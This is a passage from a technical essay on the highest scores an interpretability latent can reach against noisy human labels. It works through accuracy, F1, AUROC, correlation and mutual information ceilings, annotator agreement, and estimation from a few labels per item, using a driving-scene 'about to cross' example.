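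Lipton and colleagues also showed that a latent with no information maximizes F1 by firing on everything. For the 1,000 scenes, that gives an F1 of 2 × 310/(1,000 + 310), or 0.47. An ideal latent scores 0.885, so a score of 0.68 is about halfway between a useless latent and an ideal one.

### AUROC

Since AUROC compares yes scenes with no scenes in pairs, its ceiling depends on pairs too. Take any two scenes, with probabilities $p$ and $p'$. The chance that the annotators say yes to the one and no to the other is $p(1-p')$, and the chance of the reverse is $p'(1-p)$. The latent has to put one scene above the other before the labels arrive, so even if it picks the likelier order it loses the pair with the smaller of these two probabilities. With $\theta$ for the overall share of yes labels, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give the result as

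$$\text{AUROC}^* = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \min\{p(1-p'),\; p'(1-p)\}}{2\,\theta(1-\theta)}$$

where the average runs over pairs of scenes drawn at random.

If either scene is a clear case, the smaller probability is zero, so only pairs of borderline scenes lower the ceiling. Two scenes with $p = 0.7$ contribute 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and two with $p = 0.4$ contribute 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A mixed pair contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The average, weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs, is 0.01 × 0.21 + 0.01 × 0.24 + 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.0069. Dividing by 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 gives 0.016, so the AUROC ceiling is about 0.984.

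### Correlation

Write each label as $y = p + e$, where $e$ is the part that depends on which annotator turned up. On any scene, $e$ averages to zero. It therefore doesn't rise or fall with anything that a latent could compute from the scene, and the covariance between the latent $x$ and the labels is the same as the covariance between $x$ and $p$. But $e$ does make the labels more spread out, which increases the denominator of the correlation:

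$$r(x,y) = r(x,p) \times \frac{s_p}{s_y} \;\le\; \frac{s_p}{s_y}$$

For the 1,000 scenes, the standard deviation of $p$ is 0.411 and that of the labels is 0.462, so no latent can have an expected correlation with the labels above about 0.89.

The square of this ceiling, 0.79, is the reliability of the labels, meaning the share of their variation that a repeat labeling by other annotators would reproduce. The rule behind it is Spearman's attenuation formula, which goes back to Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*. With $R_x$ and $R_y$ for the reliabilities of two measurements,

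$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

A latent normally has the same value whenever the model processes the same scene, so its reliability is 1 and the ceiling is $\sqrt{R_y}$.

The ceiling is lower if both measures being compared are noisy. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, compares ratings of static images with ratings of dynamic ones. If each kind of rating has a reliability of 0.73, the two can't be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.73} = 0.73$, even if people find the same faces attractive in both. The observed correlation of 0.70 is close to this maximum, although it would look moderate if the ceiling were ignored. A latent tested against one of these sets of ratings would have a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.73}$, or 0.85.

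Neuroscientists have the same problem predicting the responses of real neurons, which vary even when the same stimulus is repeated. In *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) note that a correlation of 0.5 could mean an excellent model of noisy data or a poor model of clean data. To correct for this, they prefer to divide the observed correlation by its ceiling. A latent with a correlation of 0.80 on the 1,000 scenes would then score 0.80/0.89, or about 0.90.

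The division is only as accurate as the estimate of reliability. In a simulation based on psychological tests, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* applied Spearman's correction to data in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Labeling more scenes would make such an estimate steadier but wouldn't raise the ceiling. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the same point about errors of observation in general. To raise the ceiling, the researcher needs more annotators for each scene.

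### Mutual information

Before anyone looks at a scene, the uncertainty about its label is $H(Y)$. After someone has taken in everything about the scene, the uncertainty that remains is $H(Y \mid X)$, and it comes only from the choice of annotator. A latent computed from the scene can't reveal more about the label than the scene itself does, so

$$I(\text{latent};\, Y) \;\le\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

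With $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, the first term is $h(\theta)$ and the second is the average of $h(p)$ over the scenes. Here $\theta = 0.31$, so the first term is 0.893 bits. Clear scenes leave no uncertainty, scenes with $p = 0.7$ leave 0.881 bits each, and scenes with $p = 0.4$ leave 0.971 bits each, so the second term is 0.185 bits. The ceiling is therefore 0.708 bits out of 0.893.

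This ceiling only roughly determines how accurate a latent could be. *Beyond Fano's Inequality* (Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues, 2013) describes two classic bounds that connect $H(Y \mid X)$ with the lowest possible error rate. For a yes-or-no label, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound, the error rate $\epsilon$ at which $h(\epsilon) = H(Y \mid X)$, and Hellman's inequality gives an upper bound of $H(Y \mid X)/2$. With 0.185 bits, the lowest error rate must lie between 2.8% and 9.3%. It is actually 7%, but that can't be calculated from the 0.185 bits alone.

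### What a latent must do to reach each ceiling

Five latents could each reach one of these ceilings and still look quite different.

| Score | Ceiling | A latent reaches it if | Ceiling for a latent that only fires or doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | it fires exactly where $p$ is above 0.5 | 93% |
| F1 | 0.885 | it fires exactly where $p$ is above half the best F1 | 0.885 |
| AUROC | 0.984 | it ranks the scenes in the order of $p$ | 0.935 |
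| Correlation | 0.889 | it rises in a straight line with $p$ | 0.835 |
| Mutual information | 0.708 bits | it has a different value for each value of $p$, in any order | 0.585 bits |

Any value that ranks items in the same order as $p$ reaches the maximum AUROC. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that such a value can also reach the best F1 with the right threshold. The same is true of accuracy. Correlation, however, also depends on how the values are spaced. Suppose a latent has the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on scenes where $p$ is 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. It reaches the maximum AUROC and mutual information, but its correlation with the labels is 0.81, below the maximum of 0.89, because its values for the borderline scenes are too close to 0. An auditor who saw only the correlation might wrongly conclude that the latent misses the concept, when only its scale is off.

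The last column matters because many tests reduce a latent to whether it fires, which discards the difference between a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and one half turning toward the road. No latent treated this way can score above 0.935 in AUROC on these scenes, so comparing its score with 0.984 would be unfair.

The best threshold also depends on the score. Accuracy, F1 and correlation are highest when the latent fires only on scenes with $p \ge 0.7$, while AUROC and mutual information are highest when it also fires on scenes with $p = 0.4$. So a search that ranks latents by mutual information could place a latent with an F1 of 0.873 above one with an F1 of 0.885. Zhao and colleagues proved more generally that the features with the most information about a label needn't be the ones that allow the highest F1.

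### How many people stand behind each label

So far, each label has come from one randomly chosen annotator. Many datasets instead use the majority vote of a small panel, which changes every ceiling even if the annotators' opinions stay the same. Inoshita therefore argues that a ceiling is meaningless unless the researcher says how she makes the reference label.

With three annotators, the chance of a majority for yes is

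$$q = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This changes a $p$ of 0.7 to 0.784 and a $p$ of 0.4 to 0.352. The highest possible accuracy is now the average of $\max(q, 1-q)$, which is (800 + 78.4 + 64.8)/1,000, or 94.3%. The other ceilings also rise, to 0.907 for F1, 0.90 for correlation and 0.987 for AUROC. Larger panels raise the accuracy ceiling further.

| Annotators per scene | Accuracy ceiling against the majority |
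|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 3 | 94.3% |
| 5 | 95.2% |
| 11 | 96.8% |
| 101 | 99.8% |

As the panel grows, the ceiling approaches 100%, because a large enough panel will nearly always give the same majority label when opinion is split 70–30. People still disagree about the scenes as much as before, but the labels no longer reflect it. The ceiling rises slowly for scenes near an even split. If $p$ is 0.51, a panel of 1,001 people still returns a no about a quarter of the time, and if $p$ is exactly 0.5, yes and no remain equally likely however large the panel is.

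A researcher can instead keep the share of the panel that said yes. For a panel of $n$, the correlation ceiling is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_p^2}{s_p^2 + \overline{p(1-p)}/n}}$$

where the bar stands for the average over scenes. It is 0.96 for three annotators and 0.99 for ten. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses an equivalent formula as the upper bound for models of a neuron's average response to ten showings of an image.

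As the panel grows, a latent that jumps from 0 to 1 where $p$ passes one half approaches a perfect correlation with the majority vote, and a latent equal to $p$ approaches a perfect correlation with the share. Even with an unlimited panel, each latent's correlation with the other target is only 0.94.

Other ways of combining labels also change the score. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, used 343 web pages that several people had rated for controversy. He simulated a human rater by picking one of each page's ratings at random, then compared this rater with different reference labels. The median AUROC was 0.890 when the reference was the page's average rating, 0.874 when it was the most controversial rating, and 0.852 when it was also a rating picked at random. The simulated rater was the same in all three comparisons. None of these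 figures is a ceiling, since a latent isn't limited to one person's opinion, but a researcher comparing scores from two datasets could easily mistake a difference of this size for a difference between latents.

### Easy scenes hide the boundary

The ceilings also depend on how many clear cases are in the test set. Suppose the auditor either adds 9,000 scenes in which nobody is anywhere near the road or keeps only the 200 borderline scenes. Each scene's label again comes from one random annotator.

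| Score | All 1,000 scenes | With 9,000 more clear noes | The 200 borderline scenes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 99.3% | 65.0% |
| F1 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.710 |
| AUROC | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| Correlation | 0.889 | 0.922 | 0.302 |
| Mutual information | 0.71 of 0.89 bits | 0.18 of 0.20 bits | 0.07 of 0.99 bits |

People disagree about the same 200 scenes, in the same proportions, in all three columns. Adding clear no scenes raises the accuracy ceiling from 93% to over 99% because the disputed scenes become a smaller share of the total. It doesn't change F1, since the new scenes are all true negatives for a sensible latent and F1 doesn't count true negatives. F1 does change if the auditor adds or removes clear yes scenes.

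On the borderline scenes alone, even an ideal latent can reach a correlation of only 0.30, which would normally suggest that it has little to do with the concept. The maximum is this low because $p$ takes only the values 0.4 and 0.7, while each label is still either 0 or 1. Statisticians call this restriction of range. *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* traces the observation to Karl Pearson, who noticed that correlations shrink when a sample covers only part of a variable's range. A latent gets the best F1 on these scenes, 0.71, by firing on all 200, which requires no ability to tell them apart.

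The opposite mistake is probably more common, because most test sets contain many clear cases. A latent could separate the clear scenes perfectly but rank the borderline ones backwards, so that it is always higher when $p$ is 0.4 than when it is 0.7. Its AUROC would be 0.35 on the 200 borderline scenes, which is worse than guessing, but 0.970 on all 1,000 scenes, against a ceiling of 0.984. Of the 213,900 pairs of a yes scene and a no scene, only 9,900 consist of two borderline scenes, so getting most of those wrong has little effect on the overall AUROC.

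For a driving model, the borderline pedestrians may be the ones that matter most. An auditor who wants to know how a latent responds to them has to score them separately and compare the result with 0.65, the ceiling for those scenes. The gap between 0.970 and 0.984 is, in principle, evidence of a fault, but it is so small that uncertainty about the ceiling could easily account for it.

### Label flips that ignore the boundary

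A shorter derivation of a ceiling for AUROC fails for vague concepts. It assumes that every scene has a true class and that, however clear the scene is, annotators change a true yes to a no with fixed probability $\rho_+$ and a true no to a yes with fixed probability $\rho_-$.

Let $\pi$ be the share of scenes whose true class is yes and $\theta$, as before, the share labeled yes. Among the scenes labeled yes, a share $\alpha$ are truly noes, and among those labeled no, a share $\beta$ are truly yeses:

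$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\rho_-}{\theta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi\,\rho_+}{1-\theta}$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, showed that the AUROC against the flipped labels is then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{flipped}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

The formula implies that flips of this kind pull every latent's AUROC toward one half by the same proportion. The best latent on the flipped labels is therefore also the best on the true labels, and the researcher can find it without knowing the flip rates.

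To apply the formula to the 1,000 scenes, we count a scene as truly yes if most people would say yes. Then 300 scenes are truly yes, of which 30 are labeled no, and 700 are truly no, of which 40 are labeled yes. So $\rho_+$ is 0.10 and $\rho_-$ is 0.057, which gives $\alpha = 40/310 = 0.129$ and $\beta = 30/690 = 0.043$. For a latent that separates the true classes perfectly, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.914, lower than the ceiling of 0.984 derived above from the actual values of $p$.

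Both calculations have 70 labels that go against the majority, but these labels fall on different scenes. Under the flip model, an annotator is as likely to say no to a pedestrian who is already stepping into the road as to one who hesitates at the kerb. The latent gives the stepping pedestrian a high value, so when the label is no, the latent is marked wrong in nearly every comparison between that scene and a yes scene. With a vague concept, the labels that go against the majority are concentrated at the boundary. A hesitating pedestrian labeled no still ranks below all the clear yeses, so the latent gets only a few pairs wrong. The ceilings for accuracy and F1 are the same under both models, at 93% and 0.885.

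The mistake becomes obvious if someone runs the formula backwards to "correct" an observed score. An ideal latent has an AUROC of 0.984 on the 1,000 scenes, and the formula turns this into a true AUROC of 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1. Less extreme scores would also give answers that are too high, but these would be more plausible, so the researcher might not notice the error.

Foley's web pages show a similar contrast with real ratings. Foley simulated a rater in two ways, using the average rating as the reference both times. When the rater departed from the reference at a constant rate, based on the overall agreement of 64%, the median AUROC was 0.639. When the rater drew from each page's own ratings, it was 0.890. Part of this gap is artificial, because each drawn rating had also counted toward its page's average. But the constant rate also adds disagreement to pages on which everyone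 had agreed.

Constant flip rates suit slips of attention, which can happen on any scene. For hard items, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, 2016) propose a model in which flips are most frequent where $p$ is near one half, and they call it reasonable for human annotation. They prove that, under some further conditions, such flips preserve the order of the items. The latent with the best AUROC on the flipped labels is then still the best without the flips, although the simple formula for its score no longer holds. This guarantee doesn't extend to F1, because the best threshold shifts with the flip rate.

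Even this model treats flips as errors added to cleaner probabilities. If the 70–30 split over a hesitating pedestrian is part of how people use "about to cross", there may be no cleaner probability than $p$ to match.

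## Is agreement between annotators the upper limit for a latent?

A latent can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. For example, two annotators might give the same answer on 91% of scenes while a latent matches an annotator on 93%. Many researchers would suspect a mistake, because they believe that agreement between annotators is the upper limit. Low agreement does tend to go with low scores, but it doesn't set a limit on them.

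Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six explicit statements of the belief that annotator agreement limits machine performance, all from research on language processing. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim, for example, wrote that average agreement sets an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. Resnik and Lin more carefully claimed that agreement limits how well researchers can measure a system's performance, and described this as generally agreed. None of the papers cited a source, and Boguslav and Cohen could not find one, even with help from a professional literature search service.

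Five years later, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, still found the claim in prominent journals, university lectures and slides by a standard textbook's authors. Their examples include an earlier paper of Richie's own. They also describe how the belief can affect research. In 2015, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen collected new word-similarity ratings, partly because systems had already reached the level of human agreement on the older sets. If that level isn't a limit, the older sets could still have distinguished good systems from better ones.

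### Why a latent can beat a second annotator

Let $m$ be the share of annotators who would give the more common answer for a scene, so $m = \max(p, 1-p)$. A latent that always gives the more common answer matches a random annotator with probability $m$. A second annotator gives the more common answer only some of the time. With probability $m$ she gives it, and then matches the first annotator with probability $m$. Otherwise she gives the less common answer, and matches with probability $1-m$. Since $1-m$ is never larger than $m$,

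$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = m \cdot m + (1-m)(1-m) \;\le\; m \cdot m + (1-m)\,m = m$$

The latent's advantage is $(1-m)(2m-1)$. It is zero when annotators are unanimous or split evenly, and largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when they split 75–25.

In the previous section's 1,000 scenes, two random annotators always agree on the 800 clear scenes. They agree on 58% of the 100 scenes where $p$ is 0.7 and 52% of the 100 scenes where $p$ is 0.4, so their overall agreement is (800 + 58 + 52)/1,000, or 91%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.31² + 0.69² = 0.572, which makes kappa 0.79. The best latent scores higher than the annotators on every measure.

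| Score against one random annotator | A second annotator | The best latent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.855 | 0.885 |
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.984 |
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mutual information | 0.47 bits | 0.71 bits |

The gap is wide for AUROC, correlation and mutual information partly because a latent can take values between the yes and no that annotators must choose from. The correlation between the two annotators, 0.79, is the reliability of the labels. By the attenuation formula, the ceiling on a latent's correlation with the labels is the square root of that reliability, about 0.89.

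### Systems that did better than the annotators agreed

Boguslav and Cohen also looked for real systems that had scored higher than the agreement between annotators. A search service found about 100 papers that mentioned agreement and F1 close together. Six of them reported a total of 20 such systems, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting heart attacks from health records. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. The service discarded papers in which agreement was higher than the system's score, so the search can't show how common these cases are.

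Some of the 20 may owe their success to the choice of metric. Researchers often report agreement as kappa and a system's performance as F1. Boguslav and Cohen defend comparing the two for tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where nearly everything is a clear negative and the two measures almost coincide. On other tasks they can differ a good deal. On the 1,000 scenes, a system exactly as good as a second annotator would have an F1 of 0.855 and would appear to beat the annotators' kappa of 0.79.

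Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are more than noise because the systems' scores rise with annotator agreement (rank correlation 0.81). But selection alone would produce some of this correlation. If scores and agreement were unrelated and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the systems that happened to score above agreement would still show a rank correlation of about 0.47. The short proof is a better argument against the claim than the 20 systems.

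One of the six papers describes a contest to extract timelines from clinical notes, in which an adjudicator settled the final labels. Many systems did at least as well as the annotators' agreement with each other, but only a few beat the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator. Boguslav and Cohen suggest agreement with the adjudicator as a possible benchmark. This is fairer, since the systems also had to match the adjudicated labels. But it isn't an upper limit, because it measures how well one fallible person matches those labels, and a system may do better.

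### What the simulations add

Richie and colleagues used simulated data to avoid the complications of real data. Each item was a single number $x$, drawn from a bell curve centered on 0, and each annotator said yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Two annotators each labeled half of 1,000 training items. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which learns how the chance of a yes depends on $x$, to the pooled answers. Both annotators then labeled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the annotators had an average F1 of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model had an F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.35 with them.

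The formulas above predict almost the same figures. For items of this kind, the kappa between two annotators should be 0.17, and the kappa between each annotator and a system that always gives the likelier answer should be 0.35. So the model had effectively reached its ceiling, at twice the kappa between annotators.

A second experiment made the task more realistic. Annotators could have different thresholds, answer more or less consistently, or rely on a second feature that the model never saw. In half of the settings, the model sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of 54 settings. All eight exceptions involved the unseen feature, and in seven of them the model also sampled its answers. A latent has no such randomness, so the 27 settings without sampling are the relevant ones here, and the model scored higher in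 26 of them. These counts are weak evidence of how often systems beat annotators in practice, because Richie and colleagues chose the weight of the unseen feature so that both outcomes would occur.

Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the model's lead. In the earlier hidden-context example, two annotators with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 would agree on 60% of items, but a latent with its threshold at 0.5 would match each of them on 80%, because its threshold lies between theirs.

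The bigger worry for latents is that they may miss much of what people respond to, because nobody trains them to predict the labels. Even the trained systems in Boguslav and Cohen's full collection had a median score of 0.64, against a median agreement of 0.75. Richie and colleagues suspect that this shortfall is one reason people still believe agreement is the upper limit. Agreement looks like a limit if most systems score below it and scores tend to rise with it.

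### What agreement does tell an auditor

Agreement doesn't fix the ceiling, but it does confine it to a range. If $A$ is the average agreement between two random annotators, the accuracy ceiling satisfies

$$A \;\le\; \text{accuracy}^* \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Averaging the result proved above over scenes gives the left side. For the right side, if annotators agree on a scene with probability $a$, then $a = m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which gives $m = (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. Since $m$ rises more slowly as $a$ increases, the ceiling for a given average agreement is highest when annotators agree with the same probability on every scene.

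| Agreement between two annotators | Lowest possible accuracy ceiling | Highest possible accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97.4% |
| 91% | 91% | 95.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |

The common claim that agreement between annotators is the upper limit for a latent is correct if they are unanimous on some scenes and split exactly evenly on all the others. Real disagreement rarely fits this pattern. The error can be largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when agreement is 62.5%.

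The range applies to new annotators drawn at random. A latent can score above it by picking up one person's habits. Suppose a single annotator labels all 1,000 scenes and decides the borderline ones by whether the pedestrian is looking at the road, a cue that other annotators ignore. She says yes to 70 of the scenes with $p = 0.7$ and 40 of those with $p = 0.4$. A latent that follows her rule and gets the clear scenes right matches her on all 1,000, but it would match a new annotator on only 91%, the same as she would. An auditor who sees a score above the range should therefore test the latent on labels from people whose answers weren't used to choose it.

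### Noise ceilings for similarity judgments

Psychologists and neuroscientists often compare each person with the average of a group, which is a better guide to the ceiling than comparing people in pairs. When people judge how similar pictures are, for example, each person's answers become a list of dissimilarities, one for every pair of pictures, so 100 pictures give 4,950 numbers. A model produces its own list, and its score is the average of its correlations with each person's list.

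Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a guide to comparing such lists between brains and models, estimate the ceiling twice:

- For the lower noise ceiling, they correlate each person's list with the average of everyone else's.
- For the upper noise ceiling, they leave that person in the average.

The upper figure is a strict maximum for the people in the sample. Rescale each person's list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call it $z_i$. If a model's list $x$ is on the same scale, and there are $n$ people and $k$ pairs of pictures, then

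$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x, z_i) = \frac{1}{k}\, x \cdot \bar{z}$$

This is largest when $x$ is proportional to the average list $\bar{z}$, so no single list can do better. But $\bar{z}$ contains a little of each person's own noise, which a model of the whole population can't predict, so the upper figure overestimates the ceiling. The lower figure underestimates it, because an average over a limited number of other people is still a noisy estimate of the population average.

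Suppose each person's list is one shared pattern plus independent noise, and any two people's lists correlate at 0.25. A latent that matched the shared pattern exactly would correlate with each person's list at 0.5, the square root of 0.25, so the upper limit for a latent in this case is twice the agreement between annotators.

| People | Lower noise ceiling | Upper noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
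| 8 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

A researcher who used agreement between pairs of people as the limit would have set it at 0.25. But with only four people, the two noise ceilings are so far apart that they are little help in judging a model that scores 0.5.

The true ceiling lies between the two figures only on average, and only if the people are an independent, random sample of the population the researcher cares about. The averaging method must also suit the score. For a rank correlation, Nili and colleagues convert each person's list to ranks before averaging.

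Calling this ceiling the score of the "true" model also assumes that the unknown perfect model resembles the average. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* states this assumption when it applies the lower noise ceiling to repeated recording sessions. The assumption can fail, for example when half the participants group pictures by shape and half by use. The average then describes neither half, and a perfect model of one half will score below the ceiling.

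Even when everyone shares the same pattern, the highest-scoring candidate may not be the true model. Nili and colleagues simulated data from a known model and scored several candidates by Spearman's rank correlation. Two cruder candidates, which sorted the pictures into categories, scored significantly higher than the true model, and all three fell between the lower and upper noise ceilings. The true model scored highest only under a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, which gives less credit for predicting ties.

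The strict maximum also assumes that the model gives the same list for everyone. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used judgments of 100 images to test language models that were given only their captions. The best combination of captions and language model came close to the lower noise ceiling. But for each participant, the researchers used the language model layer that fitted that person best. The group average is not adjusted in this way, so the comparison favors the captions by some unknown amount. An auditor who picked a different latent for each annotator would have the same problem.

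The ceiling could be anywhere between the two figures, so a model that scores between them may or may not have room to improve. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses the lower figure for its test and flags a model only if its score is significantly below that figure.

### When several models reach the ceiling

THINGS is a collection of 1,854 photographs of everyday objects. In its odd-one-out task, people see three photographs and pick the one that fits least with the other two. The dataset has 4.7 million answers, but there are about a billion possible triplets, and in the main experiment each triplet shown went to one person. To measure the noise in the answers, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, predicted each person's answer from the most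 common answer among the other 29. The predictions were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

This is a lower noise ceiling, so a perfect model might score slightly higher, because on a closely contested triplet the most common answer among 29 people may not be the most common answer in the population. The ceiling also differs from the rate at which two participants agree, which would normally be lower, for the same reason as with yes-or-no labels.

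Avitan and Golan tested 20 vision models on this task. They allowed each model to reweight and mix its internal features so as to predict people's choices as well as possible. If $S_{bc}$ is the resulting similarity between pictures $b$ and $c$, the model's probability that someone picks $a$ as the odd one out is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where a higher temperature $T$ makes the choices more random. After this fitting, several models came close to the noise ceiling, and no single one was significantly better than all the rest. They can't all be the right account of how people see similarity.

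Avitan and Golan checked whether such a contest can pick the right model by running it on simulated answers, where the right model was known. They fitted each model to the human data and used the 67.8% figure to set $T$ so that its simulated answers were as variable as people's. One model then generated a set of answers. They fitted all 20 models, including the one that generated the answers, to this set from scratch and tested them on answers to new pictures. If the method works, the generating model should predict best. They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size.

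With a few thousand training triplets, the right model won less than 20% of the time, where chance is 5%. It won less than half the time with 100,000 triplets and less than 80% even with 4.2 million, so more data alone doesn't solve the problem. The errors also had a pattern, with one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often winning on data that other models had generated. Four of the 20 models ranked worse than second, on average, on their own data.

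The right model was hard to identify largely because of the fitting. Models whose similarities had to change most to fit people's choices were harder to recover, since the fitting had erased much of what set them apart. When the researchers restricted the fitting, they identified the right model more often, but the models predicted people's choices less well. The exact percentages depend on these 20 models and this task. The problem is worse in real studies, because the true model is usually not among the candidates.

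Matching a single latent to a concept involves much less fitting, often only the choice of a threshold. But a researcher who picks the best of many thousand latents, or learns a weighted sum of them, is also adjusting the model to the labels. If two candidates both reach the ceiling, the researcher can't use these labels to choose between them, and more labels of the same kind may not help much. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing test items on which the candidates give different results. An auditor who can't tell whether a latent stands for "about to cross" or "near painted stripes" would need clips of people stepping off the kerb away from any crossing, and of people standing beside a crossing who don't intend to use it.

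## How is the ceiling estimated from a few labels per item?

The ceilings calculated so far assume we know $p$, the probability that a random annotator says yes. When each scene has only a few labels, using the share of yes answers as $p$ makes annotators seem to agree more than they do.

Suppose three annotators label each of the 1,000 scenes. On a scene with $p = 0.7$, all three give the same answer with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so more than a third of these scenes look clear. The rest split two to one. The majority's average share of the labels is therefore 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × ⅔ = 0.79, which overestimates the true ceiling of 0.70. For scenes with $p = 0.4$, the estimate is 0.76 and the true ceiling is 0.60. With the 800 clear scenes included, the estimated ceiling is (800 + 79 + 76)/1,000, or 95.5%, instead of 93%.

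Labeling more scenes would only make the wrong figure more precise. The auditor needs more labels for each scene.

| Annotators per scene | Estimated accuracy ceiling, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 95.5% |
| 5 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 93.6% |
| 50 | 93.0% |

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the error is never in the other direction on average. For an item with $m$ labels, the estimate is too high by at most

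$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{|2p-1|}$$

With ten labels, this limit is half a percentage point for $p = 0.95$ but 12 points for $p = 0.6$. When $p$ is very close to 0.5, the limit is useless, and a different one applies, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. So a vague concept needs more labels per item than a clear one, especially for its borderline cases.

### Holding some annotators back

The auditor can check the estimate by measuring how well three annotators predict a fourth. The majority answer of the three matches the fourth's answer on 91.4% of the scenes. This is below the true ceiling because the majority of three people is sometimes the minority view in the population. On average, the two figures, 91.4% and 95.5%, lie on either side of the ceiling, much as the lower and upper noise ceilings do for similarity judgments.

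The labels that set the ceiling should also be separate from those that score the latent. Otherwise the quirks of the same three people affect both numbers, and the comparison becomes circular. Inoshita therefore splits each text's annotators at random, uses the larger group to estimate the ceiling and scores the model on the others. With three annotators per text, this leaves only two labels for the ceiling and one for the score, which makes the shortage of labels worse.

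### Split-half reliability

The ceiling for correlation is easier to estimate because it depends only on the reliability of the labels. Two labels per scene are enough to estimate reliability if there are many scenes.

The usual method is to divide the annotators of each scene into two halves at random, compute the share of yes answers in each half, and correlate the two sets of shares across scenes. This correlation, $r$, is the reliability of half a panel. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to a panel $k$ times as large as each half:

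$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With six annotators per scene, two halves of three annotators each would correlate at about 0.918. For the full panel, $k = 2$, so the reliability is 1.836/1.918 = 0.957, and a latent's correlation with the panel's share can't be expected to exceed $\sqrt{0.957}$, or 0.98. For a single annotator, $k = \tfrac{1}{3}$, which gives a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89, the same ceiling derived earlier from the true $p$. The correlation between halves varies with how the annotators are divided, so researchers average over many divisions.

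The formula assumes that the two halves are interchangeable and that annotators answer independently for a given scene. If all annotators misread the guideline in the same way, their shared mistake raises the estimated reliability.

### Pooling information across scenes

The ceiling for accuracy is harder to estimate because it depends on whether each $p$ is above or below one half. Three labels are weak evidence of that for a single scene, but labels from the other scenes can help. The table groups the 1,000 scenes by the answers of three annotators and shows how often a fourth would say yes.

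| Yes answers out of three | Expected scenes | Observed share | Fourth annotator says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 624 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 62 | 33% | 49% |
| 2 | 73 | 67% | 58% |
| 3 | 241 | 100% | 94% |

The observed shares are too extreme, and a fourth label can be used to measure by how much. Isotonic calibration, which Ushio and colleagues recommend, builds on this idea. It sorts items by their observed share and replaces the shares with the values that best fit a set of additional labels, without letting the values fall as the share rises. Ushio and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true ceiling as the number of items grows, if the shares rank the items correctly. Shares from three annotators don't, because they can't reliably separate scenes with $p = 0.7$ from scenes with $p = 0.4$, and the calibrated ceiling is again 91.4%. The additional labels also can't come from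 the same three answers, because calibration would then leave the shares unchanged.

Empirical Bayes methods first estimate how the values of $p$ are spread over the whole collection, then use this to work out the likely values for each scene. If the auditor knew that the collection contained 600, 200, 100 and 100 scenes of the four kinds, the method would give exactly 93%. But she can't work that out from three answers per scene, because each of the populations below would produce the expected counts in the table above.

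| Possible population | True accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|
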